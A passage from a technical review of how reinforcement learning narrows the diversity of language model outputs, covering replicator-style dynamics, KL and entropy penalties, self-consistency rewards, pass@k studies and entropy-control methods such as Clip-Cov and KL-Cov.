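The path training takes to the optimum also matters. Without a penalty, the plain policy gradient steadily favors the more common of two equally good answers. With a reverse KL penalty and fixed rewards, the only equilibrium has the two answers in the same proportions as the reference model. The amplification must therefore eventually reverse, but this takes a long time if the penalty is weak.

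Suppose again that the policy starts with 30% on answer A, 20% on answer B and 50% on a wrong answer, and that this starting policy is the reference model, with beta at 0.001. A rough calculation along the unpenalized path puts the penalty's pull on the ratio of A to B at about 6% of the strength of the amplification when errors have fallen to 1%, and at about a third when they have fallen to 0.1%. The pull becomes stronger than the amplification only when errors are between 0.1% and 0.01%, which is later than most runs would get.

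Replacing the reference model during training, as Guo and colleagues did, prevents even this late recovery, because the policy's proportions at that moment become the new target.

### When agreement is the reward

So far the rewards have been fixed, and each penalized objective has had a single equilibrium. Hwang and Hwang study a reward that depends on how common an answer is. In test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), a model trains on problems without known solutions. It samples a group of answers to each problem and rewards those that match the most frequent one. Such self-consistency rewards favor whatever the model already tends to answer, right or wrong.

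In their simplest version, an answer's reward is the probability that another sample agrees with it, which is p(i). With n possible answers and uniform mutation of strength c, the natural policy gradient gives:

dp(i)/dt = p(i) [p(i) − Σ p(j)²] + c [1/n − p(i)]

Suppose all answers are equally likely except for a small deviation. Selection makes the deviation grow at the rate 1/n, and mutation shrinks it at the rate c. An even spread is therefore stable only if c is greater than 1/n.

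Now suppose one answer leads with a share M and the others are equally likely. Selection and mutation balance when:

c = n M(1 − M) / (n − 1)

The right-hand side is largest when M is one half, where it equals n/(4(n − 1)). Above that value, mutation is too strong for any answer to stay in the lead. For ten answers, the two boundaries are 0.10 and 0.28, and they separate three regimes:

- If c is below 1/n, the policy commits to one answer, almost always the one that was most common at the start.
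- If c is between the boundaries, the outcome depends on the starting policy.
- If c is above n/(4(n − 1)), the policy always ends with all answers equally likely.

In the middle regime, preventing one answer from taking over requires a smaller c than undoing the takeover later. With ten answers, one starting at 20% and the rest equal, a c of 0.18 is enough to stop the leader from taking over. Once the leader has half the probability or more, undoing the takeover requires a c of 0.28.

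Hwang and Hwang prove that the boundaries are the same for the plain and the natural policy gradient. The sampling temperature affects only the speed of collapse, if training computes its log-probabilities at the same temperature. The boundaries depend on the reward. With ten answers and groups of 16, they are 0.09 and 0.24 for agreement between samples, but 0.36 and 0.77 for TTRL's majority reward. An entropy bonus also produces three regimes for the agreement reward, with the same lower boundary of 1/n. The upper boundary is 0.19 for 16 answers and 0.12 for 256.

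None of this helps a language model whose majority answer is wrong. Any term that treats all answers alike preserves the order of their probabilities, so in this mathematical model it can keep the right answer available but can't make it the most probable. Uniform mutation above the upper boundary removes any preference among the answers.

Hwang and Hwang tested the boundaries on a language model that answered 64 ten-option multiple-choice questions with a single letter each. They started from a collapsed policy and gradually raised c. The policy spread out again at 0.243 in three runs, as the theory predicted, and at 0.240 in the fourth. When they started from a spread-out policy and lowered c, it collapsed between 0.10 and 0.12, somewhat above the predicted 0.09. The agreement is close, but the questions shared parameters and mostly settled on the same letter, so each run effectively tests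 one policy rather than 64.

### Before or after GRPO's normalization

GRPO divides the reward term by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, but it doesn't divide a KL penalty in the loss. A small standard deviation therefore strengthens the reward term relative to the penalty. The equilibrium is the same as if the penalty's coefficient were multiplied by the standard deviation instead. For two outputs with rewards of 1 and 0, a forward KL penalty with coefficient 0.1 toward an even reference keeps the output with reward 0 at a probability of 4.8% without the division, but only 0.25% with it.

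Hwang and Hwang analyze a bonus that favors rare answers. If an answer appears k times in a group of G, each of those samples gets an extra −c ln(k/G). Near collapse, a group of eight that still has an effect typically contains seven copies of the leading answer and one other answer. Each copy has a majority reward of 1 and a bonus of 0.13c, while the other answer has a reward of 0 and a bonus of 2.08c. If the bonus enters before the division, the rare answer gains when c is above 1/ln 7, or 0.51. The division scales both parts equally, so it doesn't affect which is larger.

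If the bonus is added after dividing by the group's standard deviation, c must be three times as large, or 1.55, because the standard deviation here is 0.33 and dividing by it triples the reward gap. The table gives the thresholds for free-form answers, assuming one leading answer and equal probabilities for the others.

| Group size | Bonus before division | Bonus after division, to keep a spread-out policy from collapsing | Bonus after division, to undo a collapse |
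|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.514 | 1.375 | 1.554 |
| 16 | 0.369 | 0.938 | 1.526 |
| 32 | 0.291 | 0.705 | 1.674 |
| 64 | 0.241 | 0.565 | 1.946 |

With groups of 64, undoing a collapse takes a coefficient eight times as large if the bonus enters after the division.

The final experiment used free-form solutions to 128 problems from MATH-500, a standard mathematics benchmark. Hwang and Hwang chose the problems so that the model's most common initial answer was wrong for half of them. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 200 steps, with groups of eight. They counted a problem as collapsed if at least 95% of its answers agreed, and excluded problems that had nearly reached that point before training.

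Without a bonus, between 66% and 79% of problems collapsed across runs. With a coefficient of 0.6 before the division, at most 2% collapsed in any of the six runs. The same coefficient after the division had almost no effect, with between 62% and 77% collapsing. Tests with other coefficients put the threshold between 0.45 and 0.6 before the division and between 1.2 and 1.8 after it, in line with the predictions of 0.514 and 1.375.

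Preventing collapse preserved right answers but made single answers less accurate:

| Measure | Untrained model | TTRL without bonus | TTRL with bonus before division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 0.354 | 0.481 | 0.365 |
| Pass@32 | not given | 0.561 | 0.710 |
| Accuracy when a second model picks the best of 32 | 0.603 | 0.526 | 0.569 |

With the entropy bonus, a second model choosing among the samples could find more right answers, but it did even better with samples from the untrained model. So on these problems the bonus limited the damage from self-consistency training but also removed nearly all of that training's gain in pass@1. By design, the initial majority answer was wrong on half of the problems, which makes them harder than usual for a reward based on agreement. Where a checker can verify answers, the reward doesn't favor a wrong majority, so the tradeoff between accuracy and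 variety may be different.

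## Whether real language models behave this way

Language models usually give less varied answers after reinforcement learning. The evolutionary model predicts this, but so do several other explanations, so experiments are more informative when the explanations predict different results. Some results from these experiments don't fit the simplest version of the evolutionary model, in which every output has its own logit.

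### Less variety after human feedback

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) made an early systematic measurement of the loss of diversity in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They trained LLaMA 7B, a seven-billion-parameter model from Meta, to summarize Reddit posts. They first produced one version by supervised fine-tuning on reference summaries. They then trained a second version from the first by reinforcement learning from human feedback, with a reward model fitted to about 64,000 comparisons and a KL penalty of weight 0.05. They used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a predecessor of GRPO that learns an estimate of the expected reward instead of using a group average.

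They drew 16 summaries for each of 500 posts. The second version's summaries of the same post varied much less in word sequences and meaning. A third measure, based on how often summaries contradicted or implied one another, showed no meaningful difference. Summaries of different posts also became slightly more alike, so the narrowing extended to the model's general style.

These measures count bad summaries as variety, so some of the loss could come from the model learning to avoid them rather than from mode collapse. A comparison with best-of-16 sampling, which draws 16 summaries from the supervised model and keeps the one with the highest reward, without further training, helps to separate the two. With GPT-4 as the judge, its summaries did better than those of the reinforcement-learning model. On the first two measures, they were also about as varied across posts as the supervised model's,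 or more varied, so better summaries don't require a more uniform style. Kirk and colleagues don't report this comparison for repeated summaries of the same post, where the loss was largest.

Their test of the KL penalty contradicts the equilibrium theory. A larger beta should pull the policy toward the more varied supervised model, but in their runs it lowered both quality and the variety of summaries for each post. The theory assumes exact averages and training that reaches its optimum, and either assumption may not have held. Either way, the formula for the optimum doesn't reliably predict what a KL penalty does in an actual run.

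*Escaping Policy Contraction* describes the same problem in more recent models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. It measures the share of the supervised model's outputs that keep a non-negligible probability after reinforcement learning. A modified PPO raised this share by 20 to 30 percentage points, so ordinary PPO must have reduced at least a fifth of those outputs to negligible probability.

### Pass@k before and after training

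Yang Yue and colleagues provided the best-known evidence for mathematics in their 2025 paper *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They found that reinforcement learning can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k at large k, and concluded that it doesn't extend a model's reasoning beyond what the base model can already do. On AIME, an American mathematics competition, the decline appeared at k = 1,024.

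In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026), Chen, Zheng and colleagues reproduce the decline but dispute the conclusion. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, for 20 passes through about 7,500 problems, with eight samples per problem and no KL penalty. GRPO raised pass@1 on MATH-500 from 64.5% to 77.5% and lowered pass@256 from 96.2% to 93.0%. On AIME 2025, pass@1 rose from 7.4% to 10.8% and pass@256 fell from 53.3% to 46.7%. The AIME result is weak evidence because the drop amounts to only two of the competition's 30 problems. REINFORCE lowered pass@256 by 9.8 points on OlympiadBench and 8.5 points on MinervaMath, two other sets of hard problems.

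Much of the loss came late in training. Averaged over OlympiadBench and MinervaMath, pass@1 rose only from 37.3% to 37.7% between epochs 5 and 20, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. By the end, the model got at least seven of eight samples right on 64% of its training problems, up from 16%. Chen and colleagues call these late updates "overtraining". If the model already solves a problem once in eight attempts, its pass@256 on that problem is nearly 1. Further training on the problem can hardly raise that figure, but it still concentrates the model's answers.

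They offer two kinds of evidence that training can also extend what a model solves. First, they tracked the problems that the untrained model failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable, mostly early in training, but a larger number of other problems stopped being solved. Some of the apparently new solutions may be rare old ones that became more common, because a model that solves a problem 0.2% of the time still has about a 60% chance of failing all 256 attempts.

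The second kind of evidence is stronger because it comes from an intervention. Chen and colleagues restricted updates to problems on which all eight samples were wrong, and pass@256 rose above the untrained model's on both benchmarks they tested. When they used problems with more successes instead, pass@256 tended to fall, and to fall further the more successes the problems had. GRPO would get no gradient from groups that are entirely wrong, but this experiment used fixed rewards of +1 and −1, so every sampled error became less likely. This could raise pass@256 because making common errors less likely moves probability to unsampled outputs, including rare correct answers.

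Longer training doesn't always reduce coverage. Chen and colleagues also tested a version of REINFORCE that gives successes less weight than failures. Its pass@256 on AIME 2025 rose from 53.3% after five epochs to 56.7% after ten, then returned to 53.3% after 20. Each change amounts to one problem, so the result shows only that coverage needn't fall steadily. On OlympiadBench and MinervaMath, the same method lost coverage as training continued.

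### Why one prompt cannot explain the decline

Rad and colleagues treat the fall in pass@k as consistent with their model, but the model doesn't predict a fall for a single prompt. If every output has its own logit and the checker is always correct, GRPO never lowers a correct output's logit or raises a wrong one's, even with small, noisy groups. So accuracy on that prompt can only rise, and pass@k rises with it for every k, even if some correct methods disappear.

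A decline is therefore possible only if training on some problems affects others. This could happen if, for example, the model has general habits that compete across all problems. Suppose it attempts 70% of its solutions by algebra and 30% by numerical trial, and each method either always or never works on a given problem. Algebra solves 80% of problems, numerical trial solves 50%, and 10% are solvable only by numerical trial. Accuracy is then 71% and pass@256 is 90%.

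Algebra gets the higher average reward, so training favors it. When numerical trial has fallen to 0.1% of attempts, accuracy is 80%. But pass@256 on the problems that only numerical trial can solve has fallen from nearly 100% to 23%, and overall pass@256 is 82%. The evolutionary model can explain this decline if the competing types are habits shared by many prompts rather than answers to one prompt. Selection then removes the habit that has the lower average reward, even though it is the only one that works on some problems.

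### Language models built as mixtures

To make such shared habits visible, Barzdukas and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, to answer multiple-choice science questions as one of two characters. Alice answers questions labeled "A" correctly and refuses those labeled "B", while Bob does the opposite. The questions under the two labels are identical, and each response begins with the character's name. After supervised training, the model chose each name about half the time.

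They then applied GRPO to questions labeled "A" only, rewarding correct answers but not names. The probability of Alice rose to nearly 1. Accuracy on "A" increased from 40% to 63%, while accuracy on "B" fell from 40% to zero. Training on "B" had the reverse effect. Three other models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also lost all accuracy on the label excluded from training.

In a larger version, the model mixed 20 characters, each answering questions under three of six labels. Training with GRPO on labels A, D and F selected the only character that answered all three, and accuracy on the other labels fell to zero. Reinforcement learning can reweight behaviors that a model already has, with large effects on questions outside the training set.

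The experiments provide less evidence about whether language models naturally consist of competing habits, because the researchers built the mixtures deliberately. The winning character also earned strictly more reward than its rivals on the training questions. Any method that maximizes reward would favor it, so the result doesn't distinguish the plain policy gradient from the natural policy gradient, or either from less evolutionary accounts of training.

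### Training with an unreliable checker

Rad and colleagues tested another of the model's predictions, that learning should reverse when the checker accepts correct programs less often than wrong ones. They call the difference between these two acceptance rates J. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python programming problems, using GRPO with eight samples per problem and no KL penalty, and randomly flipped some of the test results used as rewards.

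Accuracy on 594 held-out problems started at about 12.8%. The table gives the average over five runs of 1,410 steps.

| J | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The direction of learning changes where the theory predicts, but the prediction isn't specific to evolution. If a is the model's accuracy and FPR is the rate at which the checker accepts wrong programs, the average reward is:

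average reward = FPR + J a

Raising the average reward raises accuracy when J is positive and lowers it when J is negative. Any algorithm that succeeds in maximizing reward should therefore reverse its effect on accuracy at the same point, J = 0.

A policy gradient that doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the rewards would give the two runs with a J of 0.3 the same average push. Rad and colleagues relate the difference in their results to formulas for late training, but those formulas favor the checker that never rejects correct programs, and the run with that checker did worse. GRPO's division by the standard deviation explains the result better. On a problem with 12.8% accuracy, the checker that rejects 70% of correct programs gives few rewards, so their standard deviation is small and dividing by it strengthens the update. With exact averages, the push is 2.3 times as strong as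 with the other checker. With groups of eight, which often contain no rewards, it is about 1.25 times as strong.

Rad and colleagues also predict that a positive J affects only the speed of learning, not where it ends. Their noisy runs were still below the noise-free run when training stopped, so it is unclear whether they would have caught up.

The reversal was faster than the single-prompt equation predicts. With a J of −0.1, accuracy should fall so slowly from 12.8% that by the time it halved, a noise-free run of the same length would have passed 99%. In the experiment, the noise-free run reached only 20.8%, while the reversed run lost nearly all its accuracy. The comparison isn't exact, because these figures are averages over held-out problems, to which learning transfers imperfectly. Rad and colleagues suggest that response length contributes to the reversal. Failing models may write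 longer responses that exceed the length limit, and the training software gives these a reward of zero, which makes the checker even more misleading. Shared parameters may also contribute, since a single bad habit, such as writing invalid code, can ruin the answers to every problem at once.

### Diversity after perfect accuracy

Few experiments on neural networks isolate the case where several answers earn equal rewards. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) come close in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, which uses a one-layer transformer that finds routes through a network of 100 points. Every valid route earned a reward of 1, and invalid routes earned 0. When they trained the model with policy gradient and no KL penalty, the variety of its routes kept declining after it reached 100% accuracy on its training tasks.

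Drift could explain this, because their policy gradient doesn't subtract the average reward and so keeps updating when every sampled route is valid. GRPO would make no updates at that point, so running both algorithms on the same task would test whether drift causes the continued decline. Wang and colleagues also found that a KL penalty preserved variety but sometimes reduced accuracy. The preserved variety is consistent with the equilibrium theory but not with what Kirk and colleagues observed.

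### Supervised fine-tuning

Much of the narrowing happens before reinforcement learning begins. Dang and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B on worked solutions to mathematics problems for ten epochs and sampled 100 solutions to each problem in GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. As training continued, the samples contained fewer different answers and fewer different sequences of arithmetic operations, and their wording became more similar. Pass@1 kept rising, but pass@4 and pass@32 peaked much earlier and then declined.

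The decline doesn't occur with every dataset. When Dang and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to train a larger model on 114,000 varied problems in mathematics, science and programming, its outputs still became less varied, but pass@k on AIME 2024 kept improving with longer training, though more slowly.

In a study of tic-tac-toe variants, Sha and colleagues found that training on a single optimal move when several exist is one cause of lost variety. They trained Qwen3-8B on either one optimal move for each position or all the optimal moves, with the same number of training examples. The models trained on single moves became much less varied than the untrained model, and those that also wrote out their reasoning chose almost deterministically. Training on all optimal moves preserved considerably more variety. Among the models that reasoned, the two kinds of training gave similar accuracy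 on positions from the training set.

Imitation should produce this result even without a policy gradient. Wang and colleagues prove for their route-finding model that supervised training reaches its optimum when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data. If the data contain only one move for a position, the best imitation always plays that move.

Supervised fine-tuning can also determine what reinforcement learning does afterward, because the plain policy gradient amplifies imbalances left by fine-tuning. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* finds that the two stages have different effects on the variety of next-token predictions and the variety of complete outputs. Comparing only the original model with the final one doesn't show how much each stage contributed.

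### Typical text and chat formatting

Human raters may prefer text that seems typical, a cause that Zhang, Yu and colleagues emphasized in *Verbalized Sampling* (2025). A reward model fitted to such ratings would give higher scores to outputs that were already common. A simple version makes the reward equal to quality plus alpha ln p_ref(i), where alpha is the strength of the preference. The optimum under a KL penalty of weight beta is then proportional to:

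p_ref(i)^(1 + alpha/beta) exp(quality(i)/beta)

Suppose two answers are equally good and the reference model gives them 60% and 40%. Without the preference, the optimum keeps those proportions. With the preference, if alpha is four times beta, the optimum gives them 88% and 12%. This narrowing would occur even under the natural policy gradient, because the preference makes the rewards unequal.

The best-of-16 results from Kirk and colleagues are some evidence that this isn't the whole explanation. Best-of-16 used the same reward model as reinforcement learning but didn't make summaries of different posts more alike. However, it is a mild form of selection, because it can raise the probability of any summary at most sixteenfold, while training can raise it much more. In mathematics, the explanation doesn't apply to the reinforcement-learning stage, because a program rather than a rater checks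 the answers, so the falls in pass@256 in Chen and colleagues' runs must have another cause.

*The Price of Format* (2025) proposes chat formatting as another possible cause of the narrowing. Chat models receive prompts in a fixed template with markers for each speaker, and the template might trigger a narrow style that the model learned alongside it. Sampling from the same model with and without the template tests this directly. If the variety returns without the template, training has tied the narrow style to the format rather than removed the alternatives.

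In Sha and colleagues' games, models that wrote out their reasoning before choosing a move usually varied their moves less than models that stated a move immediately. Reasoning reduced variety in 21 of 24 comparisons, often without making the moves more accurate. The largest reductions were in the original model, before any fine-tuning on the games, so the same parameters produced both sets of moves. Sha and colleagues suggest that a slight initial preference grows as the model writes reasons for it.

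Formatting can also affect measured accuracy. When Chen and colleagues accepted any correct boxed answer anywhere in the response, the untrained model's score improved on every benchmark. Part of the usual gain in pass@1 may therefore come from learning to present answers in the format the checker requires.

### What shared parameters change

The most serious objection to the evolutionary model is that a language model's outputs share parameters instead of having independent logits. For ordinary gradient ascent in the parameters, with small steps and exact averages, the plain rule becomes:

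dz(i)/dt = Σ K(i,j) p(j) [r(j) − r_mean]

Here K(i,j) measures how much an update that raises the logit of output j also raises the logit of output i. If K is 1 when i and j are the same and 0 otherwise, this is the plain policy gradient. For any other K, the result depends on which outputs are related.

In the earlier example, two correct answers, A and B, have probabilities of 30% and 20%, and a wrong answer, C, has 50%. With independent logits, the log-ratio of A to B rises at a rate of 0.05. If A shares some features with C, so that K(A,C) is 0.2, and B doesn't, then pushing C down also pulls A down, just enough to hold the ratio of A to B constant. With more overlap, B gains on A. A modest similarity between a correct method and a common error can therefore reverse the prediction that the more common of two equally rewarded answers pulls ahead.

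Grouping outputs into modes answers part of the objection, because any set of mode probabilities can be written as a softmax with one effective logit per mode. The plain rule holds for these effective logits if all the wordings in a mode rise and fall together, equally strongly for every mode, and if different modes don't affect one another. In the equation above, K would then be 1 within each mode and 0 between modes.

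If the strengths differ, a less common method can win because it is easier to reinforce. With A at the same 30%, B at 20% and equal rewards, B gains on A if its wordings respond to training more than 1.5 times as strongly as A's. Grouping also can't remove effects between modes or between prompts. Barzdukas and colleagues' mixtures fit the evolutionary model well partly because a single early token, the character's name, determines the rest of the response, whereas methods for solving a mathematics problem overlap much more.

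### Whether Adam follows the plain or the natural gradient

Another difficulty is that developers usually train language models with Adam, which divides each parameter's average recent gradient by the square root of its average recent squared gradient. In a toy policy with one logit per output, this would make the step depend less on the output's frequency. A rare output with probability p appears in about a fraction p of single-sample updates, so its logit's average gradient is proportional to p and the square root of its average squared gradient is proportional to √p. Dividing the first by the second gives a step proportional to √p. The exponent of 1/2 is halfway between the plain rule's 1 and the natural rule's 0. A network has no separate parameter for each output, so we can't use this calculation to predict what Adam does there.

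A direct measurement is possible with a model like Barzdukas and colleagues'. Suppose three characters start at 40%, 10% and 50%. The first two, A and B, always earn a reward of 1, and the third, C, always earns 0. After a small update, one can read the probability of each name from the model and calculate:

change in ln[p(A)/p(B)] ÷ change in ln[p(A)/p(C)]

The natural gradient gives 0, because A and B keep their ratio. The plain gradient gives 0.33, and a step proportional to √p gives 0.24. These values don't depend on the learning rate or on GRPO's division by the standard deviation, since both cancel out. The experiment would need large groups to limit noise, no KL penalty, and separate runs with Adam and with ordinary gradient steps from the same starting model. Repeating each run with the starting shares of A and B swapped would show whether one name is easier to reinforce.

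One of Barzdukas and colleagues' experiments resembles this test, though they designed it to study something else. They labeled questions with years and mixed three characters, which answered questions up to 2024, 2025 or 2026 and refused later ones. These characters made up 80%, 15% and 5% of the supervised data, respectively. The team then applied GRPO to questions labeled 2025, on which the 2025 and 2026 characters earn the same reward. Afterward, the 2025 character had a share of 81%.

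If the two successful characters began in the 3-to-1 ratio of the data, the natural gradient would preserve that ratio and the 2025 character could never exceed 75%. Under the plain gradient, the 2025 character reaches 81% when the 2024 character still has 12% and the 2026 character has 7%. The result therefore favors the plain gradient, but only slightly, because the supervised model didn't reproduce the data's proportions exactly and a small difference in the starting ratio could account for the extra six points. The split of the remaining 19% would be more informative. If nearly all of it belonged to the 2026 character, the ratio would have barely changed from 3 to 1, as expected under the natural gradient.

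## What entropy regularization achieves in practice

Entropy regularization is any change to training that keeps a policy's entropy from falling too far. The oldest form is an entropy bonus, but developers of language models also adjust the clipping limits or leave selected tokens out of the update. These methods can keep entropy high, but the extra entropy helps only if it comes from useful alternatives rather than errors or differences in wording.

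### When entropy falls and when it rises

The rate at which entropy changes follows from its definition, H = −Σ p(i) ln p(i). Its derivative is −Σ [ln p(i) + 1] dp(i)/dt, and the 1 drops out because the changes in probability add up to zero. Under the replicator equation, dp(i)/dt is p(i) [r(i) − r_mean], so:

dH/dt = −Σ p(i) [r(i) − r_mean] ln p(i) = −Cov(ln p, r)

Entropy falls when the covariance is positive, which happens when more likely outputs tend to get higher rewards. If a rare output is better, the covariance can be negative, in which case entropy rises. In the earlier example with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% and rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1, entropy initially rises at a rate of 0.19, then falls once the best output has become common. A model that is already fairly accurate before reinforcement learning mostly gives high probability to good answers, so its entropy tends to fall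 from the start.

The plain policy gradient moves each logit at the rate p(i) [r(i) − r_mean], which puts the extra factor of p inside the covariance:

dH/dt = −Cov(ln p, p [r − r_mean])

*The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives both formulas and credits the one for the natural gradient to Jiacai Liu. The extra factor can reverse the direction in which entropy changes. Suppose two correct answers have probabilities of 50% and 10%, and a wrong one has 40%. Entropy initially rises at a rate of 0.011 under the natural gradient but falls at a rate of 0.017 under the plain one, because the plain gradient makes the more common correct answer grow proportionally faster than the rarer one.

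Both formulas assume small steps and ignore sampling noise. If rewards are random, the covariance is zero on average, so the formulas predict no change in entropy. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) calculated the small effect that remains when an update multiplies probabilities, in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. With two answers, noise lowers entropy on average if the more common answer has less than about 82% of the probability, and raises it otherwise.

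### A fitted law for entropy and accuracy

Cui and colleagues trained 11 base models from four families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on automatically checked mathematics and programming problems. By default they used no KL penalty. Entropy dropped sharply at the start and kept falling toward zero. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps. By step 800, both figures were above 93%.

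They found that a simple curve fitted the relationship in each run:

R = −a exp(H) + b

In the law R = b − a exp(H), R is accuracy on test problems, H is the average next-token entropy, and a and b are constants that depend on the model and the training data. Under this law, accuracy rises linearly as exp(H), the effective number of next tokens, falls toward 1. When exp(H) equals 1, entropy is zero and accuracy is at its maximum, b − a.

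Cui and colleagues fitted the law to the first 36 training steps of the Qwen2.5 models and used it to predict accuracy over the next 200 steps. The typical error was 0.9 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in programming. Three training algorithms, including GRPO, gave the same curve.

Cui and colleagues interpret the curve as a trade, in which the policy gains accuracy by giving up entropy and stops improving when the entropy runs out. A good fit doesn't establish this, because a policy that stops making errors also loses entropy. Accuracy would therefore rise as entropy fell even if no correct method disappeared. Cui and colleagues limit the law to runs without entropy or KL regularization and acknowledge that other models and training data have produced different patterns.

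### Clip-Cov and KL-Cov

Cui and colleagues then tried the standard remedies, an entropy bonus and a KL penalty toward the reference model. The entropy bonus had little effect with a coefficient of 0.0001 or 0.001, and it made entropy explode at 0.01. A coefficient of 0.005 kept entropy stable but didn't make the model more accurate than the other baselines. The KL penalty also stabilized entropy, but it reduced accuracy.

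Their own methods act on very few tokens. For each sampled token, they subtract the batch averages from its log-probability and its advantage, then multiply the two results. The product is the token's contribution to the covariance in the natural-gradient formula, which they use as an approximation even though they train with ordinary gradients. These contributions are extremely uneven. At the first step for Qwen2.5-7B, the top 0.02% of tokens averaged 5.65, compared with 0.003 for all tokens.

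Clip-Cov randomly selects 0.02% of all tokens, drawn from those with high values, and leaves them out of the update. KL-Cov keeps the tokens with the highest values in the update but penalizes their movement away from the policy that produced the samples. The table gives average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks. Asymmetric clipping here means a higher upper clipping limit.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
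|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6% | 45.8% |
| GRPO with asymmetric clipping | 38.8% | 47.2% |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4% | 50.3% |
| KL-Cov | 40.6% | 52.2% |

These are the published averages, but an equally weighted mean of the seven scores puts Clip-Cov slightly ahead of KL-Cov at 7B, so their order is uncertain at that size. The gains over GRPO are clearer, especially at 32B, where KL-Cov raised accuracy on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 by about 15 points each. The comparison doesn't include pass@k.

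After entropy had leveled off under GRPO, it was more than ten times as high under KL-Cov. Yet Cui and colleagues found no relationship between the level at which they held entropy and the model's accuracy, as they should have if models gain accuracy by giving up entropy.

### Whether later work upheld the law

Some later papers take the law as given, including *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026). Direct tests have found exceptions.

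*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (Jin, Gao and colleagues, 2025) trains Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an adaptive entropy bonus. The bonus applies only when entropy is below a target, and its coefficient grows for as long as entropy stays there. The target was the model's entropy before training. Entropy dropped at first, then returned to around the target, while accuracy on AIME 2024 kept rising and ended at 34.0%, compared with 31.4% for GRPO without the bonus. This result is consistent with the law as a description of unregularized runs, but it shows that accuracy can improve without a lasting loss of entropy.

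The rank correlation between entropy and average accuracy also varied by task across Jin and colleagues' benchmarks, from −0.89 for programming to +0.63 for following instructions, although all the training problems were mathematical.

To separate entropy from learning, Chen and colleagues trained a model using GRPO with random rewards. Entropy fell with clipping and rose without it, and accuracy on MATH-500 could improve in either case. When they trained the same model on harder problems, with clipping, accuracy fluctuated without improving much. They conclude that entropy doesn't determine performance.

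The law's ceiling has more support, because very low entropy does slow learning. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025) proves that the size of a softmax policy's gradient is at most twice its entropy. The updates must therefore vanish as entropy approaches zero, even if the policy has not found the best answers. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) finds the same effect in practice, reporting that models at very low entropy respond little to further training data.

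Preserving entropy matters most when a developer wants to train the model again. In *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on competition mathematics and then on AppWorld, a benchmark in which a model completes tasks by operating software applications, and also in the reverse order. Models trained with GRPO in the first stage learned poorly in the second, while models that had kept more entropy continued to improve. The learning curves are averages over three random seeds. They found that accuracy was more closely related to entropy over the whole run than to entropy at the end. An early drop in entropy was associated with lower final accuracy, while a late drop did little harm.

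### Which tokens raise entropy

The covariance formulas require the advantage of every possible token, but training calculates advantages only for sampled ones. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, derived a version that needs only the sampled token. Raising the logit of one token by a small amount e changes entropy by −e S, where:

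S = p (H + ln p)

S is negative when p is below exp(−H), one divided by the effective number of tokens. Rewarding a token raises entropy if its probability is below this threshold and lowers entropy if it is above. Penalizing a token has the opposite effect.

A GRPO step also changes the logits of the tokens that weren't sampled, so the entropy change is proportional to the advantage times −(S − S_mean), where S_mean is the average of S under the policy. In the starting policy for the quadratic, only the sign error, which has a probability of 40%, has an above-average S. Rewarding any of the three correct approaches or penalizing the sign error therefore raises entropy, while penalizing the rarer slip lowers it. Averaging the formula over all possible samples gives the covariance formula for the plain gradient.

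Wang and colleagues tested the prediction by keeping only the updates from certain tokens. For correct outputs, entropy fell when they kept tokens with a positive S and rose when they kept tokens with a negative S. For incorrect outputs, the effects were reversed.

They also built two clipping methods that leave out tokens with extreme values of S. On 500 held-out mathematics problems, the better method for each model raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average accuracy from 48.0% to 49.7% and its pass@8 from 76.8% to 80.2%. For the 14-billion-parameter version, accuracy rose from 53.0% to 61.9% and pass@8 from 84.0% to 86.6%. Pass@32 on AIME also improved, but by at most about two of the 30 problems in each year's competition.

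### How clipping limits affect entropy

Ordinary clipping removes the incentive to change a sampled token's probability by more than about 20% before the model draws new samples. A good token with a probability of 1% can therefore rise to only 1.2%, while one with 80% can rise to 96%. In practice the upper limit mostly restrains rare tokens, whose growth would raise entropy.

DAPO, a modified version of GRPO, raises the upper limit to 28% and leaves the lower one at 20%. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) explains the effect on entropy by considering the two limits separately. Limiting how much the probabilities of good tokens can rise lowers entropy, while limiting how much those of bad tokens can fall raises it. A developer can therefore preserve entropy by loosening the upper limit or tightening the lower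 one.

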